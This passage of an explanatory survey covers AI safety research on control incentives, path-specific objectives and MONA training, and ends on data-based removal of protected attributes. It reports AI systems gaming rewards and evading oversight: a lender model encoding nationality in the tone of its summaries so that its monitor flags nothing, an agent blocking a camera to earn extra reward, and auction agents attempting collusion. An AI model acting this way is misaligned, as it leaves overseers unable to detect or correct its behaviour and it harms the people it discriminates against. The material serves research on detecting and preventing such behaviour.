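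Removing the incentive to control delicate state makes a system safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They also contrast their method with a computing safeguard that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before deleting a code repository. The safeguard prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker, whereas their method removes the motive for an attack and relies on accidents being rare.

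### Scoring an action as if X had not responded

Ordinary training scores an action a by the reward that follows from all its effects, including its effect on X. A path-specific objective uses the value that X would have had under some default action ā:

$$\text{ordinary score} = E[U(a, X_a)], \qquad \text{path-specific score} = E[U(a, X_{\bar a})].$$

If the balanced article is the default in the tram example, its score remains 1.0. The alarmist article now scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the recommender shows the balanced one.

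Using this objective amounts to deleting every path from the action to X in the diagram, including indirect ones, and training the system as if the altered diagram were the real one. For example, if an article persuades a reader to subscribe, and subscribers see more articles that change their opinions, the value used for her opinions must not depend on whether the article made her subscribe. With no path left from the action to X, the test guarantees that there is no control incentive over X.

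Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round takes so long that the ice cream melts. The short way is quick, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. The agent can take either route or push the person into the water:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
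| Short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Push | person goes into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An agent trained on the ordinary reward pushes the person and then takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. In a case this simple, a penalty for pushing would also work if it exceeded 9, because taking the long way earns 1.

The path-specific objective doesn't require choosing the size of that penalty. It scores the agent's options as if the person stayed where they are now, on the path, whatever the agent does. Under this scoring, pushing them would not clear the path, so the long way scores best and the agent takes it.

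If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident. After these accidental pushes it took the short way, which brought its average reward to 1.43, or 0.9 when they subtracted 11 for each push. With the same subtraction, the ordinary agent, which pushes every time, scored −1.

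They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since the agent adapts to the conditions it finds. It also means the agent has no reason to be careful. If two routes were equally quick but one risked bumping the person into the water, the objective would not favour the safer one.

### Penalties on side effects

The main alternative is to penalise side effects. General methods include attainable utility, which penalises changes in how well the system could pursue other goals, and relative reachability, which penalises making some states of the world harder to reach. When X is a user's preferences, the penalty depends on how they differ from what they would have been if the system had done nothing or taken some safe action.

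Ward, Everitt and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, apply the path test to such penalties. The system's action affects the user's preferences, which affect the penalty, which affects the total reward. So a penalty on changes in X creates a path through X, and with it a possible control incentive, even if there was none before. This is why a recommender rewarded for keeping opinions constant would hide the careful article about the tram line. In Ward and colleagues' view, a path-specific objective leaves the system with nothing to gain from influencing X but, unlike a penalty, doesn't make it work to avoid that influence.

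Each method fails in some cases where the other helps. Suppose the person on the path is about to walk away. A penalty for any change in her position gives the agent a reason to stop her, but a path-specific objective doesn't. If the ice-cream route ran past a crowd on a narrow bridge, where people might fall in by accident, only the penalty would give the agent a reason to slow down. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that path-specific objectives don't prevent echo chambers, in which recommendations and tastes reinforce each other without the system gaining from it. Adding a penalty might help, but it would restore some of the incentives the path-specific objective was meant to remove.

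### What the designer has to know

A path-specific objective requires a causal model. Someone has to decide which quantities are nodes and how they affect each other. They also have to observe X at least in part, which is difficult when X is a belief. Everitt and colleagues point out that some arrows are easy to establish because they follow from how the designers built the system and its reward. The arrow from posts to opinions is harder to establish because it doesn't follow from the design.

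Even with the right diagram, the designer may be unable to estimate the score. Farquhar and colleagues concede that experiments cannot in general identify path-specific effects over more than one time step. The problem arises when a quantity affects the reward both directly and through X. For example, subscribing raises a reader's clicks directly, which the objective should count, but also exposes her to more articles that change her opinions, which it should ignore. If the alarmist article would make her subscribe and the balanced one would not, the designer must estimate how much she would click as a subscriber if her opinions had developed as though she had never subscribed. An experimenter can observe what a reader does after one article, but not what the same reader would have done after the other.

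In a simulator, the designer can rerun the same simulated reader with the same random numbers under each article, which solves the problem. Outside a simulator, the estimate depends on assumptions about how the two histories are related. A poor estimate means that the system is optimising for readers who may not resemble the real ones, but it does not bring back the control incentive as long as the value used for X is independent of the action.

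The designer also has to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate how X would develop under some trusted policy. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule of thumb for how X usually changes, or hold X at its present value, which is reasonable if X changes slowly. A bad default can make the system useless. If pushing were the default in the ice-cream example, the agent would be scored as if the person were in the river, so it would keep trying the short way while she was still standing there.

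Finally, X has to be stable, and no one knows how to prove that it is. A designer can show that X is unstable by finding one ordinary behaviour that damages it, but no finite number of harmless behaviours proves that it is stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. That is plausible when the influence is one article from one newspaper, but less so when a recommender chooses most of what someone reads. In their own recommender simulation, preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random.

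A small change to the tram example shows what happens without stability. If the reader clicks on the alarmist article with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, its path-specific score becomes 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is higher than the balanced article's 1.0. The recommender then shows her the alarmist article, and her opinions harden exactly as they would have under the ordinary reward.

### When X and the reward share information

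In 2021, Armstrong and Gorman raised the more awkward problem that a system may systematically influence X, even though it has no incentive to do so, if X shares information with the reward. Farquhar and colleagues cite this problem as closely related to stability.

To see how, suppose that, with the original numbers, the alarmist article both hardens the reader's opinions and teaches her the names and slogans of the tram dispute. Everyone who sees the article is affected in both ways, and then clicks on the follow-up with probability 0.9. The recommender's records would look the same whether hardened opinions or familiarity with the dispute caused the clicks.

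The path-specific score depends on how the system has learned to explain the extra clicks, because it requires a prediction for a reader who knows the slogans but has kept her old opinions, and the records contain no such reader. If the system attributes the clicks to opinions, it scores the alarmist article at 0.9 and avoids it. If it attributes them to familiarity, which the objective does not hold fixed, it scores the article at 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 and shows it to everyone. An observer would then see a recommender that consistently hardened opinions and earned more clicks as a result.

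More data may not resolve this. With enough readers, a few will have learned the slogans without changing their minds, but they are likely to be unusual people, such as transport journalists. The system would then choose articles for the whole city based on what these unusual readers click.

The researchers who defined the control incentive accept that a system without one can still influence X, but say the concept was only ever about instrumental goals. A system can use X as a means to its reward only if the diagram allows a control incentive over X. They added the word "instrumental" to the name in 2021 to clarify this. Everitt and colleagues state explicitly that the definition excludes side effects, even when every optimal policy changes X in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues respond by making stability an explicit requirement, and note that several earlier methods had relied on it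 implicitly.

This reply successfully defends the definition, but it does little to help a designer who wanted readers' opinions left alone. It also covers two cases that need different remedies. If familiarity makes people click, the hardening of their opinions is a side effect, the objective is working as designed, and only a cap or penalty on the hardening will help. But if hardened opinions cause the clicks and the system wrongly attributes them to familiarity, the recommender is rewarded for influencing readers in the way the designer meant to prevent. The remedy then is a better experiment, such as teaching some readers the slogans through a neutral article and checking whether they click more.

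Separate training processes can also interact in ways the simple path test misses. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of actor-critic training, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's reward is the critic's score, and no path leads from the actor's action through the state of the world to that score. But training makes the critic predict the real reward, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world.

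### Intention, impact and learned habits

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines an impact incentive as a system's tendency to influence X, whether this helps it earn reward or is a side effect. He also gives a graphical test for ruling it out. A designer who doubts that X is stable should look for an impact incentive, because a system with no control incentive could still influence X as a side effect.

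*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says, roughly, that an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it, even though he knew the fire would. The paper proves that the path test for a control incentive also determines whether a diagram allows this kind of intention.

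Under this definition, the ordinary recommender in the tram example intended to harden opinions. If the balanced article were guaranteed to harden them too, it would score 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, which is better than the alarmist article's 1.3. The recommender that has a path-specific objective and attributes the clicks to familiarity did not intend the hardening, because the same guarantee would leave the balanced article's score at 1.0. Both recommenders show the same article and have the same effect on the reader. Ward and colleagues note that their definition captures what lawyers call direct intent, and that a broader notion, indirect intent, also includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Under the broader notion, both recommenders would have intended the hardening.

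They also give a version of the definition that relies only on behaviour, so that an experimenter can infer a system's intentions from how it adapts when the environment changes. The two versions are equivalent if the system adapts optimally.

Researchers also use the path test to check new training methods. *MONA* (2025) uses it to prove that an agent trained on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of each action has no control incentive over later states. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over all of these states.

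These proofs concern optimal behaviour, and trained systems can depart from it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language model agent in a grid with two equally good routes to its goal, one of which passed a useless key. The key had no causal effect on the reward, so the agent had no control incentive over it, yet it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

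## Experiments with learners that could gain from a forbidden strategy

Experimenters test whether learners adopt a forbidden strategy by training them in small artificial worlds where they could gain from it. Because the experimenters write the rules, they know how much learners can gain from the strategy and can recognise it when it appears.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it is present but not revealed, meaning the behaviour would improve the learner's performance but more capacity or training would not lead the learner to adopt it. Most developers deliberately hide at least one incentive by keeping the test set out of training, because a model would score better on the test if it had memorised the answers.

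A recommender can make its predictions more accurate by driving away users who are hard to predict. This incentive stays hidden if the training algorithm corrects each prediction separately, because training then never links current recommendations to the later audience. A path-specific objective would remove the payoff for driving users away. Hiding the incentive leaves that payoff in place, so an engineer who changes the algorithm for an unrelated reason may reveal it.

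Krueger and colleagues tried adding population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own inner loop. At regular intervals an outer loop ranks them, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies their settings. Both loops use the same measure of performance. But a learner's performance when it is ranked depends partly on what it did earlier, so the outer loop can select for behaviour whose benefits come later.

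### A bad guess that makes the next one easier

Their simplest test is a prediction problem. At every step, the learner guesses two numbers drawn from normal distributions with mean zero. Its loss is the squared error, so the best guess for both is zero. The experimenters added a rule that if the learner's guess for one of the numbers is above 0.5, the other number will have no variance at the next step.

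If a number has variance 1, guessing g gives an average loss of 1 + g², so a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current loss. If the other number also has variance 1, the same guess reduces the next loss by 1. The guess is a poor prediction, but it makes the learner's future task easier, much as a recommender might show people something they don't especially want because it will make them more predictable.

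Learners almost never used the forbidden strategy when trained by ordinary gradient descent, but they often did when trained with population-based training and a large population, even though the loss was the same.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The other test uses reinforcement learning. In each round the learner cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did in the round before:

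| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises a learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The experimenters trained their learners to maximise only the current round's reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. Cooperating is the forbidden strategy because it gives up reward now to improve the learner's later situation.

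Without an outer loop, the standard learners defected. Under population-based training, many of them cooperated, especially when the population was large and rankings were frequent. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent rankings give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

Rankings ten rounds apart would favour cooperation because by then a steady cooperator is earning more than a steady defector. Cooperation also appeared when the outer loop ranked the learners after every round, for a less obvious reason. Krueger and colleagues work through an example with five cooperators, each earning 0. One switches to defecting, earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −0.5. The outer loop then copies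 one defector over the other, so defection does not spread. If the example ran for one more round, both defectors would earn −0.5, less than the three cooperators, and the outer loop would start to replace them.

Two further controls separated two possible causes. The first replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over an interval. Cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round, so a longer horizon can be enough to produce it. The second had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action. If cooperation and defection were equally common in the previous round, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that mostly repeats its previous action cooperates mainly after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects mainly after defecting, which earns −0.5. Its averages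 can then fail to show that defecting is better.

In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner ended up cooperating most of the time. In those runs, its value estimates for both actions stayed close to −0.07, and the behaviour persisted when the experimenters extended training from 3,000 steps to 50,000. They had to start the Q-learner in a cooperative state with a planted memory of a bad defection. Without this setup, it always defected. Still, the result shows that a learner trained only on immediate reward can adopt the forbidden strategy because its habits correlate with its circumstances.

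### Moving learners between worlds

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so cooperating raises a competitor's rank instead of the learner's own.

In both small tests, context swapping reduced the forbidden behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It also stopped the Q-learners from settling into cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten learners ranked after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

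Krueger and colleagues then tried it in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts what the current user will click and puts an article in the top position. Seeing an article raises that user type's interest in its topic, and user types return more often the more they like what the recommender shows them. The simulation can test whether a new training method makes these changes larger, but it is not evidence that real recommenders change people, because the researchers built both effects into it.

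With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, users' interests moved further and faster, and the mix of users changed faster. In most runs a single type of user came to dominate within a few hundred steps. Better predictions might have caused some of the change in users without any selection for changing them, so the experimenters also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those from population-based training had changed their users more when accuracy was above 60% but less when it was below, perhaps because only fairly good predictors can benefit from changing users. The overall pattern held as long as the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

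Context swapping had no significant effect on the drift under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues believe the technique doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the simulation diverge over time, so the best recommendations in one are no longer the best in another.

### Path-specific scores in the same simulation

Farquhar and colleagues returned to this simulation in 2022 to test path-specific objectives. They changed only the score that the outer loop used to rank the recommenders. The new score measured how well a recommender would have done if its recommendations had not affected users' preferences.

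They tried three defaults for those preferences. One kept them as they were at the start, another let them develop as they would under random recommendations, and the third made each user type's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step. Across 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift by similar amounts, though random recommendations worked marginally best. Accuracy hardly changed, and the scoring added less than 15% to training time. Users' loyalty to the site shifted as much as before. The experimenters intended this because they considered it legitimate for a recommender to win loyalty through good service.

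But preferences kept drifting, because people in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. The new score could remove only the extra drift that came from ranking recommenders on their effects on users, since the rest was a side effect of accurate recommendations.

The experiment also helped explain why context swapping ended up increasing drift. Moving between copies slowed learning, so drift was lower at first. But the variety of copies eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and more accurate recommenders caused more drift. Stopping the run early would have made context swapping look effective. Farquhar and colleagues add that each learner returns to the same copy after a full rotation, so the method weakens the control incentive without removing it.

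### A lender penalised for mentioning nationality

In *MONA* (2025), a language model plays the lender. The experimenters generated short loan applications giving each applicant's age, income, expenses, gender, education, occupation and nationality. They marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of these answers. They then made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected applicant English. Comparing income with expenses therefore predicts the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality always predicts it.

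The lender earns +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A lender that uses nationality can average 1. One that relies on cash flow averages

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4,$$

and no lender without access to nationality can expect to do better, because the reversals are random. An average well above 0.4 is therefore evidence that nationality has influenced the decisions.

The lender was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model much weaker than current ones. It first read the application and summarised the relevant factors, then made its decision from the summary alone. Another copy of the model rated each summary from 0 to 10 for any mention of nationality or hint at it, and the experimenters converted the rating into a penalty of up to 1. The lender's prompts did not mention nationality. The experiment therefore tests a penalty combined with restricted access to information,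 and provides little evidence about whether a model would obey an explicit instruction to ignore nationality.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also counted towards the summary that led to it. In all five training runs, the lender's average rose above 0.4, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002. The summaries didn't mention nationality, but their tone varied with it. An English applicant's finances sounded more doubtful than a Welsh applicant's with identical figures, and the decision step responded to the difference.

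To confirm this, the experimenters changed the nationality on each application and nothing else, including the answer they counted as correct. The lender's score fell sharply, so nationality was causing its decisions. A bank would especially need this check because it would have no equivalent of the 0.4 ceiling. Its model's accuracy on past loans might be high for legitimate reasons, and its monitor would flag nothing.

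### Rewarding each step separately

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") trains each step only on that step's reward, so later rewards cannot reinforce it. To keep the system from becoming short-sighted, an overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be and adds that judgement to the reward. In the loan experiment, the monitor's rating served as this approval, so both methods used the same information and differed only in whether the reward for the decision also counted towards the summary's reward.

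With MONA, the lender averaged about 0.4, and changing the nationality on the applications made almost no difference. A summary with a slanted tone received no more reward than a neutral one, so training did not favour the slant. The decision step still received its own reward and learned to make good use of the financial facts it was given.

David Lindner, one of the researchers on the project, gave a more general argument on the podcast AXRP (2025). He said the preparatory steps of a long hack often look strange to people, who would then rate them lower even without working out what the system was doing. The slanted summaries in the loan experiment looked ordinary enough to pass the monitor, so this argument doesn't explain that result. The result depended instead on the overseer giving no extra credit for the slant. If the overseer had preferred confident or cautious summaries for applicants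 of one nationality, MONA would have trained the lender to write them.

The result also depends on dividing the task in two. If the decision step could have read the original application, using nationality would have raised its reward immediately, and MONA would have encouraged this. The paper says that the method cannot prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as a flattering reply that people rate highly. In a follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, the team points out that chatbot training on human ratings of individual replies is already close to this one-step approach.

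### A penalty with the wrong sign

In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the lender earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The results barely changed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the lender still left nationality out of its summaries and used it through the tone of those summaries.

So the lender was not hiding nationality in response to the penalty. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality in a loan decision. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, so it would have reinforced a slanted tone more readily than an open mention of nationality. They offer this as speculation, but it is consistent with another of their experiments. In early versions of a programming task, the model rarely tried to cheat,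 and ordinary reinforcement learning did not teach it to. The follow-up post also cites Arditi and colleagues, who rewarded models for using nationality in a variant of the loan task and found that they encoded their reasoning even without a monitor.

Because of the accident, the original experiment does not show that penalising a model for mentioning X teaches it to conceal X, since the same thing happened when mentions earned a reward. The experiment still shows that a penalty on mentions can fail to restrain use. Mentions were already close to zero before the penalty could have any effect, so the monitor's measure (M in the earlier arithmetic) no longer tracked X, and the lender was free to use nationality more and more.

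### Approval based on outcomes

An overseer who finds a summary hard to judge might prefer to judge it by the decision it leads to. The researchers tested this by giving each summary to a copy of the model that was no longer being trained, which then decided on the loan. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. They still trained each step separately, but the slanted tone returned, and changing the nationality label again changed the decisions.

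The frozen copy could not learn a code, but none was needed because it already treated a doubtful summary as a reason to reject, much as any reader might. A summary that sounded doubtful about English applicants therefore earned more approval. A related test suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning began the same way. Early in training, a frozen model did nearly as well with the lender's summaries as the lender itself. Later the gap widened, which suggests that the lender's two steps had become better coordinated.

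The paper warns that a more capable overseer could reintroduce the problem even without looking at any real outcome. Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market to forecast how well each summary will do. Traders might notice that a summary's tone reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without saying why. The overseer would then approve the summary because its tone reveals nationality, which the overseer was meant to exclude.

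Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step seems sensible to someone who has not seen its results and is not relying on an accurate forecast of them. The drawback is that the system cannot learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. The researchers saw MONA as preparation for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring would usually be enough.

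### What later tests add, and what a small world leaves out

In the loan experiment, MONA may only have kept the lender from discovering the slant, but it can also remove a strategy that an agent has already learned. The paper shows this in a grid where an agent earns a reward for each box it pushes into a hole. The designer wants only one box delivered, so a camera ends the episode once it sees a box go in. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in another box. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, training with MONA stopped it from doing so. Blocking became more common as they let rewards from further ahead influence each action. Krueger and colleagues had seen something similar when an outer loop extended the horizon of short-sighted learners.

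Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reanalysed the data released with the original paper on the grid experiment. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and the MONA agent never did. This confirms the published contrast, but Heath did not independently repeat the full training. His new experiments replaced the ideal overseer with imperfect ones, including classifiers trained to predict whether the agent would behave as intended or cheat. None of the resulting agents cheated often. The best agent trained with a learned overseer never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent.

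That is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe, because Heath's agents had little opportunity to learn to block the camera. He trained them for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and they had barely learned to push a box. Heath attributes their poor performance to too little training.

The MONA team had the same difficulty in an experiment they left out of their main results. Two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions, where both could have earned more by agreeing to take turns winning at very low prices. They sometimes tried to coordinate, even exchanging their price limits, and their rewards rose when they did. But ordinary reinforcement learning never led them to collude consistently, so the experiment could not test whether MONA would have prevented it. The team attributes this to the complicated training set-up. If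 the models had never briefly colluded, someone might have concluded that they had no incentive to.

Positive results are easier to interpret. The recommender simulation shows that changing the training method can increase a forbidden effect while the performance measure stays the same, and the loan experiment shows that a lender can use nationality without triggering a reasonable monitor. One clear case is enough to show that each of these things can happen. The results do not show how often they happen in deployed systems, because the experimenters chose the conditions to make the forbidden strategy worthwhile.

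In the loan experiment, the gain from using nationality was very large because it matched the right answer 100% of the time. If it had matched only 72% of the time, with errors independent of those in cash flow, the best possible average would have been 0.44, barely above the 0.40 available without it. The published runs don't show whether training would produce a slanted tone for so small a gain, or whether anyone would notice it in the scores.

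The artificial applications were also unusually easy to clean. The only other clue to nationality was cash flow, which was related to the right answer. Deleting one word from each application before the model read it would therefore have held any lender to 0.4. That would not be enough for a real application, which also includes an address and an employer.

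## Experiments that remove the forbidden quantity from the data

The simplest way to enforce a negative objective is to delete the forbidden quantity, X, from the data before training. A lender can drop the nationality column, and a language model developer can filter out every text that mentions a trait the model should not acquire. Deletion often fails because other variables still carry information about X, a problem called redundant encoding.

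### How other columns stand in for nationality

Suppose a lender's old records cover 1,000 applicants of nationality A, of whom 90% repaid, and 1,000 of nationality B, of whom 70% repaid. The lender deletes nationality and keeps two columns, address and employer. Each column alone correctly predicts nationality for 80% of applicants, and their errors are independent. Assume also that among applicants of the same nationality, address and employer are unrelated to repayment.

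Training pushes the model to predict repayment accurately. Nationality predicts repayment in these records, and address and employer together predict nationality, so they predict repayment too. The training algorithm therefore gives them weight, although no column in the data is labelled as nationality. If both columns indicate A, the applicant is from A with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, and the best estimate of the chance of repayment is 89%. If both indicate B, the estimate is 71%, and if they disagree, it is 80%.

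A lender that approves everyone above 75% will approve 96% of applicants from A and 36% of those from B. With the nationality column, it would have approved everyone from A and nobody from B. Deleting the column helped some applicants from B, but a gap of 60 percentage points remains. More columns would widen the gap again. A majority vote among five independent clues, each right 80% of the time, identifies the nationality in 94% of cases, and a vote among nine such clues identifies it in 98%.

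Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measure redundant encoding by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the remaining columns at once. Their score is the probability that this model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A score of 0.5 means the columns give no information about the attribute, and 1 means they identify it perfectly. The two columns in the example score about 0.90. Checking columns one at a time would miss cases where several columns predict the attribute weakly on their own but strongly together.

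The target can also carry information about X. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage before anyone has chosen the inputs. Ceccon and colleagues simulated a related problem by changing some favourable outcomes in the training data to unfavourable ones for the disadvantaged group only. They found that combining these biased labels with proxies could be far more harmful than having few members of the group in the data, a problem that had received more attention.

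### When a model uses a proxy

A high score on that test shows that the columns contain information about nationality, but a model might not rely on it. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as using a proxy for X if some intermediate result in its calculation is strongly associated with X and changing only that result can change the output.

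X and the intermediate result must each predict the other. In one example from Datta and colleagues, a bank's applicants live in four postcodes, two white and two black. A rule that approves only the two white postcodes is proxy use, because testing whether a postcode is white gives the same answer as asking about race. They count a rule that approves one white and one black postcode as harmless, because its test does not predict race, even though the postcode column does.

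Datta and colleagues also describe a bank that favours white postcodes but hides it by offering loans to people who have shown little interest and would probably decline, so that its offers show no association with race. An auditor who looked only at applications and offers would have trouble telling this bank from the harmless one, so the definition requires access to the model's code. They prove that a definition of proxy use cannot satisfy a set of natural requirements if it considers only what the intermediate steps compute and ignores how the program is written.

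In its simplest form, the definition requires a perfect association, so it would not cover the lender with two columns, whose guess at nationality is sometimes wrong. Datta and colleagues call this version too strong for practice and treat it as a starting point. They also leave people to decide whether a proxy use is wrongful, since the law may excuse some uses on grounds of business necessity.

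### When ignoring the proxy is enough

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal diagram of the applicant instead of the model's code. Nobody can run an experiment that assigns people a new nationality, but it makes sense to ask what would happen if someone moved house. A prediction R shows no proxy discrimination through a proxy P if setting P to any value leaves the distribution of R unchanged:

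$$P(R \mid do(P = p)) = P(R \mid do(P = p')).$$

Here *do* means that someone sets the value from outside, as opposed to selecting people who already have it.

Leaving the proxy out of the inputs meets this condition if the proxy does not affect any of the inputs that remain. If it does affect them, ignoring it is not generally enough. Suppose that address affects savings because rents differ:

$$\text{savings} = a \cdot \text{nationality} + b \cdot \text{address} + \text{noise}$$

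$$\text{score} = c \cdot \text{address} + d \cdot \text{savings}.$$

Setting the address to p adds (c + db)p to the score, which is zero for every p only when c = −db. Suppose living in a certain district reduces an applicant's savings by €2,000, and the lender gives one point per €1,000 saved. A lender that ignores addresses then scores everyone who lives there two points lower. To cancel this effect, it has to use the address and add the two points back.

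The condition allows nationality to affect the score by other routes, such as the term a above. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the benevolent viewpoint. Under the sceptical viewpoint, every causal route from the protected attribute to the prediction is suspect unless it passes through a variable the designer has accepted as legitimate, such as an applicant's choice of department in university admissions. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no test based only on the statistics of applicants, predictions and outcomes can always determine whether a predictor meets the sceptical standard, because different causal diagrams can produce the same statistics.

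So even if a bank has deleted a column, an auditor still needs either the model's code to apply Datta's definition or a credible causal account of the applicants to apply Kilbertus's.

### Removing X from a model's internal vectors

Text has no nationality column that researchers could delete, and a person's dialect, vocabulary and topics can all reveal who they are. Researchers have therefore tried to remove X from a model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes from its input and uses to produce its output.

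One method trains an adversary to predict X from the model's representation, while training the model to perform its main task and make the adversary fail. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this on tweets, with the tweet author's race, gender or age as X. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained on the frozen representation recovered the attribute well above chance.

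Training changed the representation to defeat one adversary, which was itself still changing. A later classifier with time to learn was a harder test. The adversary's accuracy was again a noisy measure M, here of how much information about X the representation contained, and training reduced that accuracy more than it reduced the information.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, similarly found that gender bias could still be detected in word vectors after debiasing. Word vectors represent each word as a point in space, with related words close together. An earlier debiasing method identified a direction that separated words such as "he" and "she" and removed it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Those words no longer leaned male or female along that direction, but words with the same gender stereotype still lay near each other. After debiasing, a classifier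 trained on 1,000 words correctly identified the original leaning of about 89% of other words, compared with about 98% before.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Failures like these led to methods with proofs. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) changes each representation h as little as possible, in mean squared distance, so that its average is the same for every value of X:

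$$E[h \mid X = A] = E[h \mid X = B].$$

Once both groups have the same average h, no linear predictor, meaning one that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h, can do better than giving everyone the same answer. This holds if the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), as the usual training losses are. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. For a linear predictor, that average prediction is the prediction at the group's average h. Both groups share that average, so giving everyone that one prediction would do at least as well. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear predictor can do better than a constant answer.

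The guarantee does not cover non-linear predictors. Suppose a representation is a single number, which is −2 or +2 for applicants from A and −1 or +1 for those from B, with equal probability. Both averages are zero, so LEACE would change nothing, but the absolute value reveals every applicant's nationality. The next layer of an ordinary neural network could compute that absolute value with two units. Even a simple cut-off, which guesses A when the number exceeds 1.5 and B otherwise, is right for half of the applicants from A and all of those from B, or 75% overall if the groups are equally large. The theorem allows this because counting errors is not a convex loss.

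The averages are also guaranteed to be equal only on the data used to compute them. They may differ for new applicants or after the model is trained further. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extended erasure to some families of non-linear predictors, but protection against one family did not reliably protect against the others. Linear erasure is therefore useful when the designer knows that whatever reads the representation is linear, such as a simple scoring model on top of a frozen network. It offers much less assurance in the middle of a deep network.

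### A preference passed on through numbers

Developers often train a language model, the student, on text written by another model, the teacher. They usually want some of the teacher's abilities without all of its traits, and one precaution is to filter out text that shows an unwanted trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a student can acquire a trait from data that contain no reference to it.

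Their teacher was a language model instructed to love a particular animal, such as owls. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers. Then they fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists, meaning they continued training an existing model on this small new dataset. The student never saw the instruction about owls. With GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, the share of the student's answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12% to over 60%.

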